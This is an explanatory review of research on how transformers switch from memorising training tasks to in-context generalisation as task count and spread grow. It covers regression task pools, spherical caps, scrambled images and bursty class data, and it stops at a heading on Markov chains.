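# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks as the number of training tasks grows

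## Tasks, context and the two optimal predictors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, which is the average error of the network's predictions on the training data. A network can reach a low loss by storing details of that data in its weights (memorisation) or by learning a procedure that also works on new data (generalisation). Since about 2022, researchers have run controlled experiments on how the balance between the two depends on the number of distinct training tasks. Networks trained on a few tasks tend to memorise them and fail on any other, while networks trained on many tend to work out each task from examples, including tasks that were not in the training data.

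Interest in the subject comes from large language models, which can often translate English into Italian when given a few sample translations, even if their developers never trained them on that task. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example. The sample translations are the context. In-context learning means solving a task from the examples in the context, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning means answering from what training has stored in the weights, without using those examples. The tasks in a large collection of text are hard to count or to separate from one another, so researchers build small artificial settings in which they choose the number of tasks.

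Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions and brings in information from those that match. A multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network, then transforms the result. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe the attention step as retrieval from the context and the multilayer perceptron step as a nonlinear operation on what has been retrieved.

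The best-known setting is the linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a vector w of d numbers. Before training, the researchers draw K such vectors from a standard normal distribution, and this task pool stays fixed. To make a training sequence, they pick one w from the pool, draw L random inputs x, and compute y = w·x + ε for each, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The network receives the pairs in order, but never w, and has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The training loss is the squared error of these predictions, averaged over the sequence. After training, the researchers test the network separately on new sequences from the K tasks in the pool and on sequences from freshly drawn tasks.

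### Four counts

"More data" can mean more distinct tasks (K), more training sequences in total (n), more sequences per task (n/K), or more examples in the context (L). In the base configuration of Raventós and colleagues, d is 8, L is 16, and training runs for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, so n is 128 million. With a pool of 1,024 tasks, each task supplies about 125,000 sequences, all different because the inputs and noise are new each time. Doubling the length of training doubles n and n/K but leaves K unchanged.

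Papers use the same words for different counts, which makes their results easy to misread. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, use exactly one sequence per task, so their "number of tasks" is both K and n. They prove that the excess error of a simplified attention model falls, in the worst case, roughly as d² divided by that number, but the bound cannot separate the effect of new tasks from that of extra sequences. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, use "samples per task" for the number of examples in one context, which is L. They also distinguish the context length in training from the possibly shorter one at test time. Their error bound has a separate term for each, and no amount of extra training data removes the term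 for a short context at test time.

Lu and colleagues treat each count as a separate quantity. In their theory, K and L grow in proportion to d, while n grows in proportion to d². When K is smaller than n, some tasks must repeat, and a network can benefit from having stored a task only when there are repeats.

### Storing a task and storing a text

In disputes about privacy and copyright, "memorisation" usually means that a language model has stored a particular passage word for word. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that such a claim requires showing that the model gives the training passage a higher probability than it gives to similar text from outside the training data. Otherwise the passage may simply be easy to guess. The language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings (a token is a word or part of one) of Wikipedia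 passages that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings of passages that were.

Memorising a task is different from memorising a training sequence. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network that has memorised the chains can work out which of them produced a sequence and retrieve that chain's transition probabilities, even if the sequence never occurred in training. The same is true of regression, where the weight vector w recurs but the training sequences don't, so the network gains nothing by storing a sequence.

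Testing on fresh data, the usual check for overfitting, will not reveal that a network has memorised its training tasks if the fresh data comes from those same tasks. Yin, Tucker and colleagues made this point in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) about meta-learning, which trains systems to pick up new tasks quickly. In one of their examples, a network receives pictures of an object, each labelled with its angle of rotation from that object's own reference position, and must give the angle for another, unlabelled picture. If training includes only a few objects, the network can store every reference position, recognise the object in the unlabelled picture and ignore the labelled ones. It will then work on new pictures of the training objects but fail on a new object.

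In that example the query alone reveals the task. In regression the inputs x have the same distribution whatever w is, so even a network that has stored the whole pool must use the context to identify the task. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) calls the first case task memorisation and the second task identification. Under task memorisation, accuracy on known tasks is high from the first query and does not rise with further examples. Under task identification, accuracy rises with more examples, but only on tasks close to those in training. A general learning algorithm also improves on unseen tasks. A network that improves as its context grows may therefore still only be looking up stored tasks, and testing it on new tasks is the way to find out.

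*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines unintended memorisation as the information a model contains about its specific dataset, and generalisation as the information it contains about the process that generated the data. Stored tasks can count as either, depending on how the process is defined. If the process is "pick one of these K vectors", the vectors are part of the process, so storing them is generalisation. If it is "draw a vector from the normal distribution", the K vectors are only a sample, and storing them is memorisation. Research on task pools uses the second definition.

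### The two predictors

Regression makes a good test bed because the best possible predictor has an exact formula. For squared error, the best prediction of y is its average value given everything in the context. Because the noise averages to zero, this equals the average of w given the context, multiplied by the new x. The average of w depends on how well each candidate w fits the examples and on the prior, which determines which candidates were possible in the first place. Raventós and colleagues derive the best predictor for two priors.

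Suppose first that w must be one of the K vectors in the pool, each equally likely. The best estimate is then

ŵ(mem) = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_K w_K, with p_k proportional to exp(−E_k / 2σ²)

where E_k is the sum of the squared errors that stored task k makes on the examples in the context, and the weights p add up to 1. This is the memorising predictor, which the literature often calls dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". It is an average of the stored tasks, weighted by how likely each makes the observed values. A task that fits badly gets an exponentially small share. With no examples yet, all shares equal 1/K and the estimate is the mean of the pool.

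Now suppose that w can be any vector from the standard normal distribution. The best estimate becomes

ŵ(gen) = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs in the context, y is the column of their values and I is the identity matrix. This is the generalising predictor. Statisticians know it as ridge regression: ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, which is stronger when the noise is larger and matters less with every further example. The formula contains no stored task and stays the same for every K. The memorising formula contains all K vectors, or K × d numbers.

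The same two predictors exist outside regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines the memorising predictor as an average over the tasks in the pool and the generalising predictor as an average over the full distribution behind the pool, with tasks weighted by how well they fit the context. In one of the paper's settings, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the context is a series of draws. The memorising predictor averages over the K urns from training, giving more weight to those that better fit the draws. The generalising predictor uses the number of times each colour has been drawn so far, with a small constant added to each count.

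### A pool of two slopes

A small example shows how much the two estimates can differ. Let d be 1 and let the pool contain two tasks, with slopes +1 and −1. Let σ² be 0.25 and every x equal 1, so that each example is one noisy reading of the slope. The terms shared by the two stored tasks cancel, and the memorising estimate simplifies to tanh(Σxy/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1. The generalising estimate is Σxy/(Σx² + σ²).

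Suppose a new task has slope 0.3, with noise left out of the observed values to simplify the arithmetic. After one example, with y = 0.3, the stored slope +1 is off by 0.7 and the stored slope −1 by 1.3. Their weights are 91.7% and 8.3%, so the weighted average is 0.83. Ridge regression gives 0.3/1.25 = 0.24.

| True slope | Examples in context | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
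| 0.3 (new task) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 (new task) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On the new task, more examples make the memorising estimate worse, because they move it towards the nearer stored slope, +1. On the task from the pool, the memorising estimate is right almost immediately, while ridge regression still shrinks its estimate towards zero. Gibson and colleagues note the same advantage for Markov chains, where identifying a stored chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one.

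With the noise put back, the mean squared error of the estimate after a single example, averaged over the two slopes in the pool, is about 0.07 for the memorising predictor and 0.20 for ridge regression. For slopes drawn from the standard normal distribution, it is about 0.43 for the memorising predictor and still 0.20 for ridge regression.

### Why generalisation is a puzzle

Every training sequence comes from the pool, so the training loss reflects only the first of those two comparisons and is lower for the memorising predictor, however large the pool. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for any given context, the memorising estimate approaches the ridge estimate as K goes to infinity, so with a very large pool ridge regression is nearly optimal even on the training tasks. At every finite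 K, however, a network that behaves like ridge regression has not minimised its expected training loss. It could lower that loss by specialising in the tasks of the pool, but its loss on all other tasks would rise.

In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the transformer generalised before the pool was large enough to make the two predictors practically the same. It switched from memorising to generalising between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, where it matched ridge regression on new tasks and the memorising predictor was still clearly worse.

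Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalisation in this setting "rather paradoxical". They write that, given the training objective, it would seem hopeless for a model to infer a task from outside the pool, and that if a model does so, it must be because it failed to reach the optimum. This follows from the formulas, but they don't explain why the failure is useful. A network could miss the optimum in many ways, most of which would not help on a new task. Limited room in the weights might explain why a network does not store 30,000 vectors, but Wurgaft and colleagues ask why, of all the solutions that underfit the pool, it learns the one that matches the distribution the pool came from. They also ask why some networks learn that solution first and lose it later, as training on the same pool continues.

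## Regression experiments: how many tasks, and how widely spread

Researchers had already trained transformers on in-context regression with an unlimited supply of tasks, drawing a new vector w for every sequence. These networks learned to predict like ridge regression, which is optimal in that case. Raventós and colleagues instead trained the same kind of network on finite pools of different sizes, up to 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks, and compared each trained network with the memorising and the generalising predictor.

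The base network is a small version of GPT-2, with 8 layers, 2 attention heads (comparisons that run side by side in a layer) and a vector of 128 numbers at each position. The main comparison keeps the base configuration of 8 dimensions, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, and changes only the pool.

### Comparing a network with two known optima

Two methods can have the same average error on seen and on new tasks and still give different answers. Raventós and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the network and each of the two predictors. They gave the network and the predictor the same contexts, and took the mean squared difference between their answers, divided by d. A small distance to ridge regression means that the network gives nearly the same answers as ridge regression does, even if it computes them differently.

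Knowing the optima also lets researchers measure how much error is due to the network, by subtracting the lowest possible error from the total. Nobody can calculate that minimum for ordinary text, so a failure on a new task might only mean that the examples did not contain enough information.

With pools of up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the network's error was almost the same as the memorising predictor's on seen tasks and much higher than ridge regression's on new tasks. With larger pools, its error on seen tasks rose above the memorising predictor's, while its error on new tasks fell towards ridge regression's. The memorising predictor also improves on new tasks as its pool grows, but far more slowly.

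### The point where more data has the opposite effect

These errors change smoothly with K and show no obvious threshold. One could choose the K at which the network's error comes within, say, 10% of ridge regression's, but a different cut-off or a longer training run would give a different K.

Raventós and colleagues instead increased the amount of data, raising the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024 while keeping the pool and the number of steps fixed. Up to about 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data brought the network closer to the memorising predictor. From 2¹⁵ tasks upward, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even on the tasks in the pool, where ridge regression is the worse method. The second result is unexpected because the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss at every K.

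Increasing the number of sequences per task from about 7,800 to about 31,000 makes the network worse at new tasks when it trains on 2¹⁴ tasks, but better when it trains on 2¹⁵.

This change of direction defines the task-diversity threshold K*. When the distance to ridge regression on new tasks is plotted against the number of training tasks, with one curve for each amount of data, the curves cross at K*. More data increases the distance when there are fewer than K* tasks and reduces it when there are more. Finding the crossing requires no cut-off, and in these experiments it stayed in the same place when the amount of data changed, although the curves moved.

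With more data, the networks on either side of K* move in opposite directions, so the change from one behaviour to the other becomes steeper. Raventós and colleagues expect it to become a sudden jump in the limit of infinitely many sequences per task. They call it a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change such as freezing. The jump is an extrapolation, because every network in the study was trained on a finite amount of data.

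### Would longer training undo it?

Larger batches add data, but they also make each training step less noisy. Raventós and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 256 sequences per step and twice as many steps, and the curves crossed at the same K. They also trained networks with 128, 256 and 512 sequences per step, adjusting the number of steps so that each network saw the same total number of sequences. At every pool size, the three networks' distances from each predictor matched. Within this range, the number of sequences per task determined the outcome, regardless of how they were divided into steps.

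Undertraining is a more serious worry. Below the threshold, a network's distance to ridge regression first falls, then rises as the network moves to the memorising predictor. The rise starts later for larger pools, so a network above the threshold might also move to the memorising predictor if it were trained for longer.

To check, Raventós and colleagues used a smaller network, with 4 layers and vectors of 64 numbers, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They trained it for 500,000 steps and for 2 million steps, with 512 sequences per step, and the threshold was the same. For pools of up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as K^0.47, so doubling the pool delayed it by about 39%. For larger pools, the distance to ridge regression was still falling at step 2 million, well after the minimum predicted by the power law. Above the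 threshold, the learning curves looked very much like those of a network trained on unlimited tasks.

If large pools differed from small ones only in waiting time, the power law should have continued. Its break is good evidence that networks learn differently from large pools, but it does not rule out a much later turn. The step size also shrank to zero by the end of each run, which makes a late turn less likely. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

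Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They reproduced the change from memorising to generalising in regression experiments with 8 dimensions and 32 examples per context, then followed networks trained on pools of tasks large enough that they kept generalising through 100,000 steps. With pools of 256 and 512 tasks, the networks kept approaching ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues would expect, but they also approached the memorising predictor, apparently faster. On a scale from 0 (ridge regression) to 1 (the memorising predictor), they were still drifting towards 1.

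A network cannot keep approaching both predictors indefinitely, because they are a fixed distance apart. Once its answers lie directly between theirs, moving closer to one means moving away from the other. Wurgaft and colleagues think it likely that all their networks would eventually reach that point and turn to memorising, though perhaps only after very long training. This is also an extrapolation, and some of their own results count against it, since several of the curves levelled off well before 1 under a constant step size. With a decaying step size, some came closer to full memorisation, but the effect depended heavily on details such as the number of warm-up steps.

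Carroll and colleagues, who also found a threshold, list several possible reasons why networks above it never leave ridge regression, but reach no firm conclusion. The network may lack the capacity to store the pool accurately enough, training may be too short, or the network may lose its ability to change because many of its weights shrink to almost nothing late in training. Short training is a less convincing explanation because networks near the threshold came closest to ridge regression well before the end of their runs. A finite experiment can show which predictor a network resembles when training stops and in which direction it is moving, but not where it would end up with unlimited training.

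### Is it only a blurred memory?

Perhaps a network trained on a large pool of tasks still stores them all, but only roughly. The stored versions would also roughly fit tasks that lie between them, so the network could do fairly well on new tasks without having learned anything like ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues built such a predictor by replacing each stored task in the memorising predictor with a small Gaussian cloud around it. They chose the cloud width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. A width of zero gives the memorising predictor itself, while very wide clouds make the predictor treat tasks far larger than any real ones as plausible. The best width clearly improved on exact memory, but from 2¹³ tasks upward the transformer still did better on new tasks, even though the blurred predictor had the unfair advantage of a width optimised for the test. Blurring every stored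 task by the same amount therefore cannot account for what the network does.

They also tested networks on tasks that lie between two tasks of the pool. For a pair of stored vectors, they moved step by step from one to the other and kept the length of the vector at the average of the two, because a plain mixture of two random vectors would be too short. The midpoint of such a path is usually far from every task in the pool:

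- With 2⁵ tasks, the network's error matched that of the memorising predictor along the whole path and was high in the middle.
- With 2¹⁰ tasks, the network beat the memorising predictor at the midpoint but did not reach the level of ridge regression.
- With 2¹⁵ tasks, just above the threshold, it did as well as ridge regression even at the midpoint. The memorising predictor still failed there.

The weights also suggest that networks trained on large pools of tasks arrive at much the same solution as networks trained on unlimited tasks, for which ridge regression is the optimum. Raventós and colleagues trained one small network on K tasks and another on unlimited tasks, averaged each pair of corresponding weights, and measured the resulting network's loss on the K tasks. Such an average usually works badly if the two networks have found unrelated solutions. When K was about 2¹³ (8,192) or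 more, the averaged network worked nearly as well as the two originals, but below that it was much worse. This threshold only approximately matches the point at which the small network's behaviour changes, which is around 2,900 tasks.

These results do not depend on the tasks coming from a normal distribution. The researchers also drew each component of w from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so ridge regression is no longer the best predictor for new tasks. They used a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as the reference. The threshold again lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

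### What moves the threshold

The threshold number of tasks varies widely between set-ups. The first five rows of the table come from Raventós and colleagues, who located the threshold where the curves cross. The last row comes from Carroll and colleagues, who classified the networks by their behaviour at the end of training.

| Network | d | L | σ² | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
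| 8 layers (base) | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| 4 layers (small) | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | between 2,048 and 4,096 |
| 12 layers | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | about 16,000 |
| 12 layers | 16 | 32 | 0.5 | about 33,000 |
| 12 layers | 32 | 64 | 1 | about 66,000 |
| 2 layers (Carroll and colleagues) | 8 | 16 | 0.125 | between 128 and 362 |

The rows with 12 layers show the effect of dimension. Raventós and colleagues used a larger network here so that it could match ridge regression in 32 dimensions, and they raised the context length and the noise along with d. Each doubling of d roughly doubled the threshold. They tested only three values of d, and the crossing gives K* only approximately, but the number of tasks the memorising predictor needs grows much faster. To do well on new tasks, it needs a stored task near every possible one, and the number needed grows exponentially with d. With about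 a million tasks in the pool, the transformer was about equally close to ridge regression at every dimension tested, while the gap between the memorising predictor and ridge regression widened as d increased.

Weight decay, a training rule that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, lowers the threshold. The threshold fell consistently as Raventós and colleagues increased the strength of weight decay over three orders of magnitude. Beyond the threshold, however, networks with strong weight decay were further from ridge regression than those with little. The results led the researchers to suggest that ordinary training has a hidden effect similar to weight decay, which would explain why networks generalise even without it.

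Larger networks need more tasks before they generalise, at least up to a point. For the small network, adding layers and lengthening the vectors each raised the threshold, which fits the idea that a network generalises when it can no longer store all the training tasks. But longer vectors made no difference for the base network, although they should have let it store more tasks. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits the small network but not the base one. If so, something other than a lack of capacity must stop the base network from memorising 2¹⁵ tasks.

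Capacity alone does not easily explain the threshold that Carroll and colleagues found. Their network has 2.65 million weights, more than the roughly 1.6 million in the layers of the base network, yet its threshold is about a hundred times lower. The smaller networks they tried had slightly lower thresholds even than that. The two studies differ in depth, noise, training schedule and definition of the threshold, so the gap has no single obvious cause. The gap does show that a figure such as 2¹⁴ is specific to one experimental set-up rather than a general constant of transformers.

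### Leaving part of the task space empty

In all these experiments the new tasks come from the same distribution as the pool. A large pool contains tasks in all directions, and no experiment tests a region that training left out. The number of tasks is only one property of a pool, and Turnbull and Simon argue that how closely the pool resembles a Gaussian distribution matters more.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how widely the tasks were spread. Their task vectors have 10 dimensions and length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. They took training tasks only from a cap of this sphere, meaning all vectors within a given angle of a chosen point. A cap of 90° is half the sphere and a cap of 180° is all of it. They drew a new task for each training sequence, about 7.4 million over the whole run, so the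 number of tasks was practically unlimited and only their spread differed between networks.

They trained 12 ten-layer transformers on caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 50 noise-free examples per context. They then tested each network in narrow bands from the pole to the opposite side of the sphere. With caps smaller than about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low and almost the same in every direction, including directions that had never occurred in training. They located the change by dividing the variation in error between bands by the average error, a ratio that dropped sharply near 120°. Since the caps differ by 15°, the exact angle could be slightly higher or lower.

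The change to generalisation came at a cap of about 120° in both 10 and 3 dimensions. In 10 dimensions, a cap of that size covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of the surface lies near the equator. In 3 dimensions it covers only 75%, so the angle to the furthest training tasks seems to matter more than the share of the surface they cover.

The best predictor for tasks from the cap is the counterpart of the memorising predictor for a finite pool. It assumes that every task lies in the cap, so for a task outside, it can do no better than choose the nearest one inside. With a cap of 120° and a test task at 175°, the nearest task in the cap is 55° away, which gives a squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The transformer did far better. Goddard and colleagues attribute this, as with finite pools, to the transformer not reaching the optimum for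 its training data. Even transformers trained on caps of 45° had some success on the far side of the sphere.

Specialising also helped the networks trained on small caps beat ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the task, on tasks from their own caps when contexts were short. They needed fewer examples because their training had covered only a narrow range of directions for w. With long contexts this advantage disappeared, and the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. The networks trained on large caps performed much like least squares at all context lengths, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero once they had 10 noise-free examples.

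Goddard and colleagues looked for the same change under other conditions:

| Condition | Cap angle at which the network generalises |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | about 120° |
| The same in other dimensions, from 3 upward | about 120° |
| The same with 2, 3 or 10 layers | about 120° |
| Linear regression with σ² = 0.25 | about 135° |
| Classification into two groups by the sign of w·x | about 135° |
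| Nonlinear function, all 12 parameters on one sphere | about 60° |
| Nonlinear function, one sphere for each layer's parameters | about 135° |

The nonlinear function in the last two rows is a tiny neural network with one hidden layer, which the transformer has to infer from examples. When the researchers changed how they drew this network's parameters, the angle went from 60° to 135°, so 120°, like 2¹⁴ tasks, is not a universal constant. They also tried the reverse, with tasks from the whole sphere and inputs x only from a cap. The networks then began to generalise at about 105°, though the change was much less clear-cut.

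In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, more dimensions raised the number of tasks required, and more layers did so for the small network. Neither noticeably changed the required angle. Limited capacity to store tasks could explain why the number depends on the size of the network, but it does not explain why the angle stays fixed when the supply of tasks is unlimited.

### Number and spread together

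Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks and their spread together. They trained networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from each of the 12 caps, and repeated the whole grid four times, for a total of 480 networks. They tested every network on new tasks near the pole, which lie inside every cap, and on tasks on the opposite side of the sphere. They scaled the errors so that the largest possible was 1, and counted an error below 0.01 as good generalisation.

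The networks fell into three groups. Those trained on few tasks failed on new tasks everywhere, even inside their own cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could handle new tasks inside it but failed on the opposite side. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded in both places. The boundaries between the groups run diagonally, so the number of tasks a network needs depends on how widely they are spread. A few tasks scattered over a wide cap leave large gaps, and networks trained on them did badly even on new tasks from the same cap.

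Networks need both many tasks and a wide spread of tasks to generalise. In the earlier experiments, networks with a practically unlimited supply of tasks still became specialists when those tasks came from caps well below 120°. A network trained on only four tasks from the whole sphere just learns those four. The pool sizes in this grid are not directly comparable with the 2¹⁴ of Raventós and colleagues, because this grid uses a fixed error limit and they used a crossing of curves, and because the networks here had 50 noise-free examples.

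*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a simplified transformer with linear attention still has a threshold in the number of training tasks when those tasks favour some directions over others. The threshold's position does not depend on the test tasks.

A network can generalise even when its training tasks do not fill a connected region. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 network on multiples of three cosine waves, with only one of the waves in each sequence. The network then predicted unseen mixtures of all three almost without error. When they trained it on multiples of a single wave, the error grew as the test functions moved away from that wave. They prove a corresponding result for linear attention. If the training tasks come from two separate subspaces,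 the error on tasks at any angle between them comes arbitrarily close to the noise level, given long enough contexts. With only one training subspace, the error depends on the angle between the test task and that subspace.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning often appears to go beyond its training data because the new tasks are combinations of training tasks. This cannot fully explain the results for spherical caps. Even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions, so every vector in the space is a combination of tasks from the cap, yet the network trained on it failed on the opposite side. One difference is that Kwon and colleagues draw each task and its negative with equal probability, while the tasks in a small cap all point in nearly the same direction. A network can therefore lower its training loss on a small cap by assuming that direction. Goddard and colleagues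 observed such a shortcut in a network trained on a 45° cap, which early in training behaved as if only the part of x along the pole mattered and later began to use the other directions.

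## Experiments on classification, Markov chains and modular arithmetic

In linear regression, similar tasks have similar answers, and both optimal predictors have exact formulas. Researchers have looked for the same change from memorising to generalising in settings that lack one or both of these features. They found it in every setting, but it was not always sudden, and increasing the number of tasks was not always enough to cause it.

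### Scrambled images

Kirsch and colleagues made thousands of classification tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of every image with the same random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. Two sevens still resemble each other within a task, but not across tasks. A transformer received up to 100 images from one task and had to predict each label from the image and the labelled images before it.

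A multilayer perceptron, trained for comparison, saw one scrambled image at a time and had no context. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, but it never succeeded on a new task. The transformer also only memorised tasks when there were few to train on, and with more it moved on to task identification. It began to learn new tasks from their examples only when it was large enough and there were at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks.

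After training on scrambled MNIST digits, the transformer could also classify images of clothing. Given 99 labelled examples from Fashion-MNIST, it classified the next image correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a classifier trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent. On colour photographs from CIFAR10, the transformer reached only 19%, where guessing gives 10%.

Kirsch and colleagues examined the change more closely by training a smaller transformer 32 times at each of several pool sizes, with different random starting weights. The final training losses fell into two groups with almost nothing in between. Runs in one group had memorised, and their loss rose with pool size because a larger pool is harder to store. Runs in the other group had a lower loss and generalised. Some runs ended in this second group from about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did with still larger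 pools. Near the threshold, pool size therefore determined how many runs generalised, and an average over runs would have hidden the split. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes such changes to the different speeds at which networks learn the two solutions.

Near the threshold, the runs that generalised reached a lower loss than the runs that memorised, contrary to what the regression puzzle might suggest. A perfect memorising predictor would have had the lowest loss of all, but the runs that memorised were far from perfect. The sharp split may depend on the images, since the change was much smoother when the tasks were made from Fashion-MNIST.

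Adding tasks could also hurt performance when training time was limited. With large pools of tasks, the loss hardly moved for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one case, and then dropped suddenly. This plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. After 50,000 steps, some networks trained on many tasks with small batches had neither memorised nor generalised. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same label order for part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to learn first.

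### Classes with fixed labels

The scrambled tasks reuse the same ten labels with different meanings, so the context helps a network predict them. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) removed most of that benefit by giving every class one permanent label, as in ordinary image classification. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by a ninth, the query, whose label it had to predict.

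In "bursty" sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight context characters. The network could answer correctly by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from earlier training. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not rely on naming the most common label. In the other sequences, the eight characters were random and hardly ever included the query's class, so the network had to recall the label from training.

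A task here is a single item-label assignment, and K is the number of classes. To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the network two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, and then asked for the label of one of them. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but kept the query's class out of the context.

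With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of classes, K, from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. The shift was gradual, and the researchers identified no threshold. Each class appears less often when K is larger, but this did not explain the result, because the network with 1,600 classes had stored far fewer labels even after the same number of appearances per class. Rotating and mirroring the characters to make 12,800 classes produced a further shift towards in-context learning. This result is less conclusive because some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so they had several labels. In a separate experiment, giving classes several labels was enough on its own to strengthen in-context learning.

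Having many classes did not help unless the sequences were also bursty. Reading the context helps a network little if the context rarely contains the answer, however many tasks there are.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found the same effects in a much simpler setting. Each class is a Gaussian cluster with a random centre in 63 dimensions, and each item is its class's centre plus noise. The K classes share 32 labels, and the context holds eight labelled items. The network has two attention layers followed by a small classifier. In-context learning became stronger and in-weights learning weaker with more classes, more context items from the query's class, and noisier items. Reddy suggests that more classes and more noise slow down the storing of labels, while more context items from the query's class speed up the learning of the in-context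 method.

The two studies had different results on mixed data. Chan and colleagues' transformer still relied on the context when a tenth of its training sequences could be solved only by recall. Reddy's network always ended up storing the labels if its training data included any such sequences. Reddy had expected this, because a network that uses only the context cannot reach the lowest possible loss on a mixture. Chan and colleagues' larger transformer generalised without reaching the optimum for its training data, as the regression networks did above the threshold.

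Reddy did find a sudden change, but over training time. At first the network picks one of the labels in the context at random, which raises its accuracy from 1/32 to about 1/8. Accuracy then jumps as an induction head forms. This is a circuit in which one attention layer attaches each item to the label after it, and the next layer finds the item that matches the query and copies its label. A model that reduced the induction head to two adjustable numbers, with a classifier on top, reproduced all the effects of the training data. The early guessing was useful, because when Reddy made it pointless by including every possible label in every context, only two of six runs learned the in-context method.

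Later papers investigate why repetition matters. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) splits burstiness into how often a pair recurs in the context and how reliably the same second item follows the first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form more slowly in longer contexts, and suggests that burstiness helps by bringing items of the same class closer together.

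Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, prove that if a transformer's weights start on a certain low-dimensional surface, they stay on it throughout training on look-up tasks of this kind. A few coordinates therefore describe the whole course of training, and the researchers use them to derive how the data determines whether in-context or in-weights learning emerges. They have only experimental evidence that networks starting elsewhere move towards the surface.

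### Common and rare classes

In the experiments so far, all classes were equally common, whereas in a language a few words occur constantly and most are rare. Chan and colleagues imitated this with a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the class at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0 all classes are equally common, and a larger α concentrates more of the data in a few classes.

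One experiment trained a network on 12,800 classes, whose frequencies became more uneven as α increased. At α = 0, where all classes were equally common, the network learned from the context and stored almost no labels. When the distribution was very uneven, it stored the labels of the common classes but lost the ability to learn new classes from the context. At α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, it both stored the common labels and learned new classes from the context well. The ten most common classes then make up about 29% of all items, which is enough for the network to store their labels, while the thousands of rare classes still make learning from the context useful. The network did not store the labels of rare classes at any α.

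Reddy's small network also combined the two at α = 1. According to Reddy, the network quickly stores the common classes, while the rare ones keep the loss high enough for the in-context method to develop. Once that method works, the loss is close to zero for every class, so further training does little to make the network store anything else. K alone describes an uneven pool poorly, because the same 12,800 classes include a small set that the network sees often enough to memorise and a large set that it doesn't.

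The combination was less complete than these scores suggest, because Chan and colleagues' main test counted only the network's preference between the two labels in the context. When networks trained at α = 1 could choose among all labels, they did noticeably worse, though still better than chance, because they often failed to use what they had learned from the context and answered with a label that was not in it.

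### Four strategies for Markov chains

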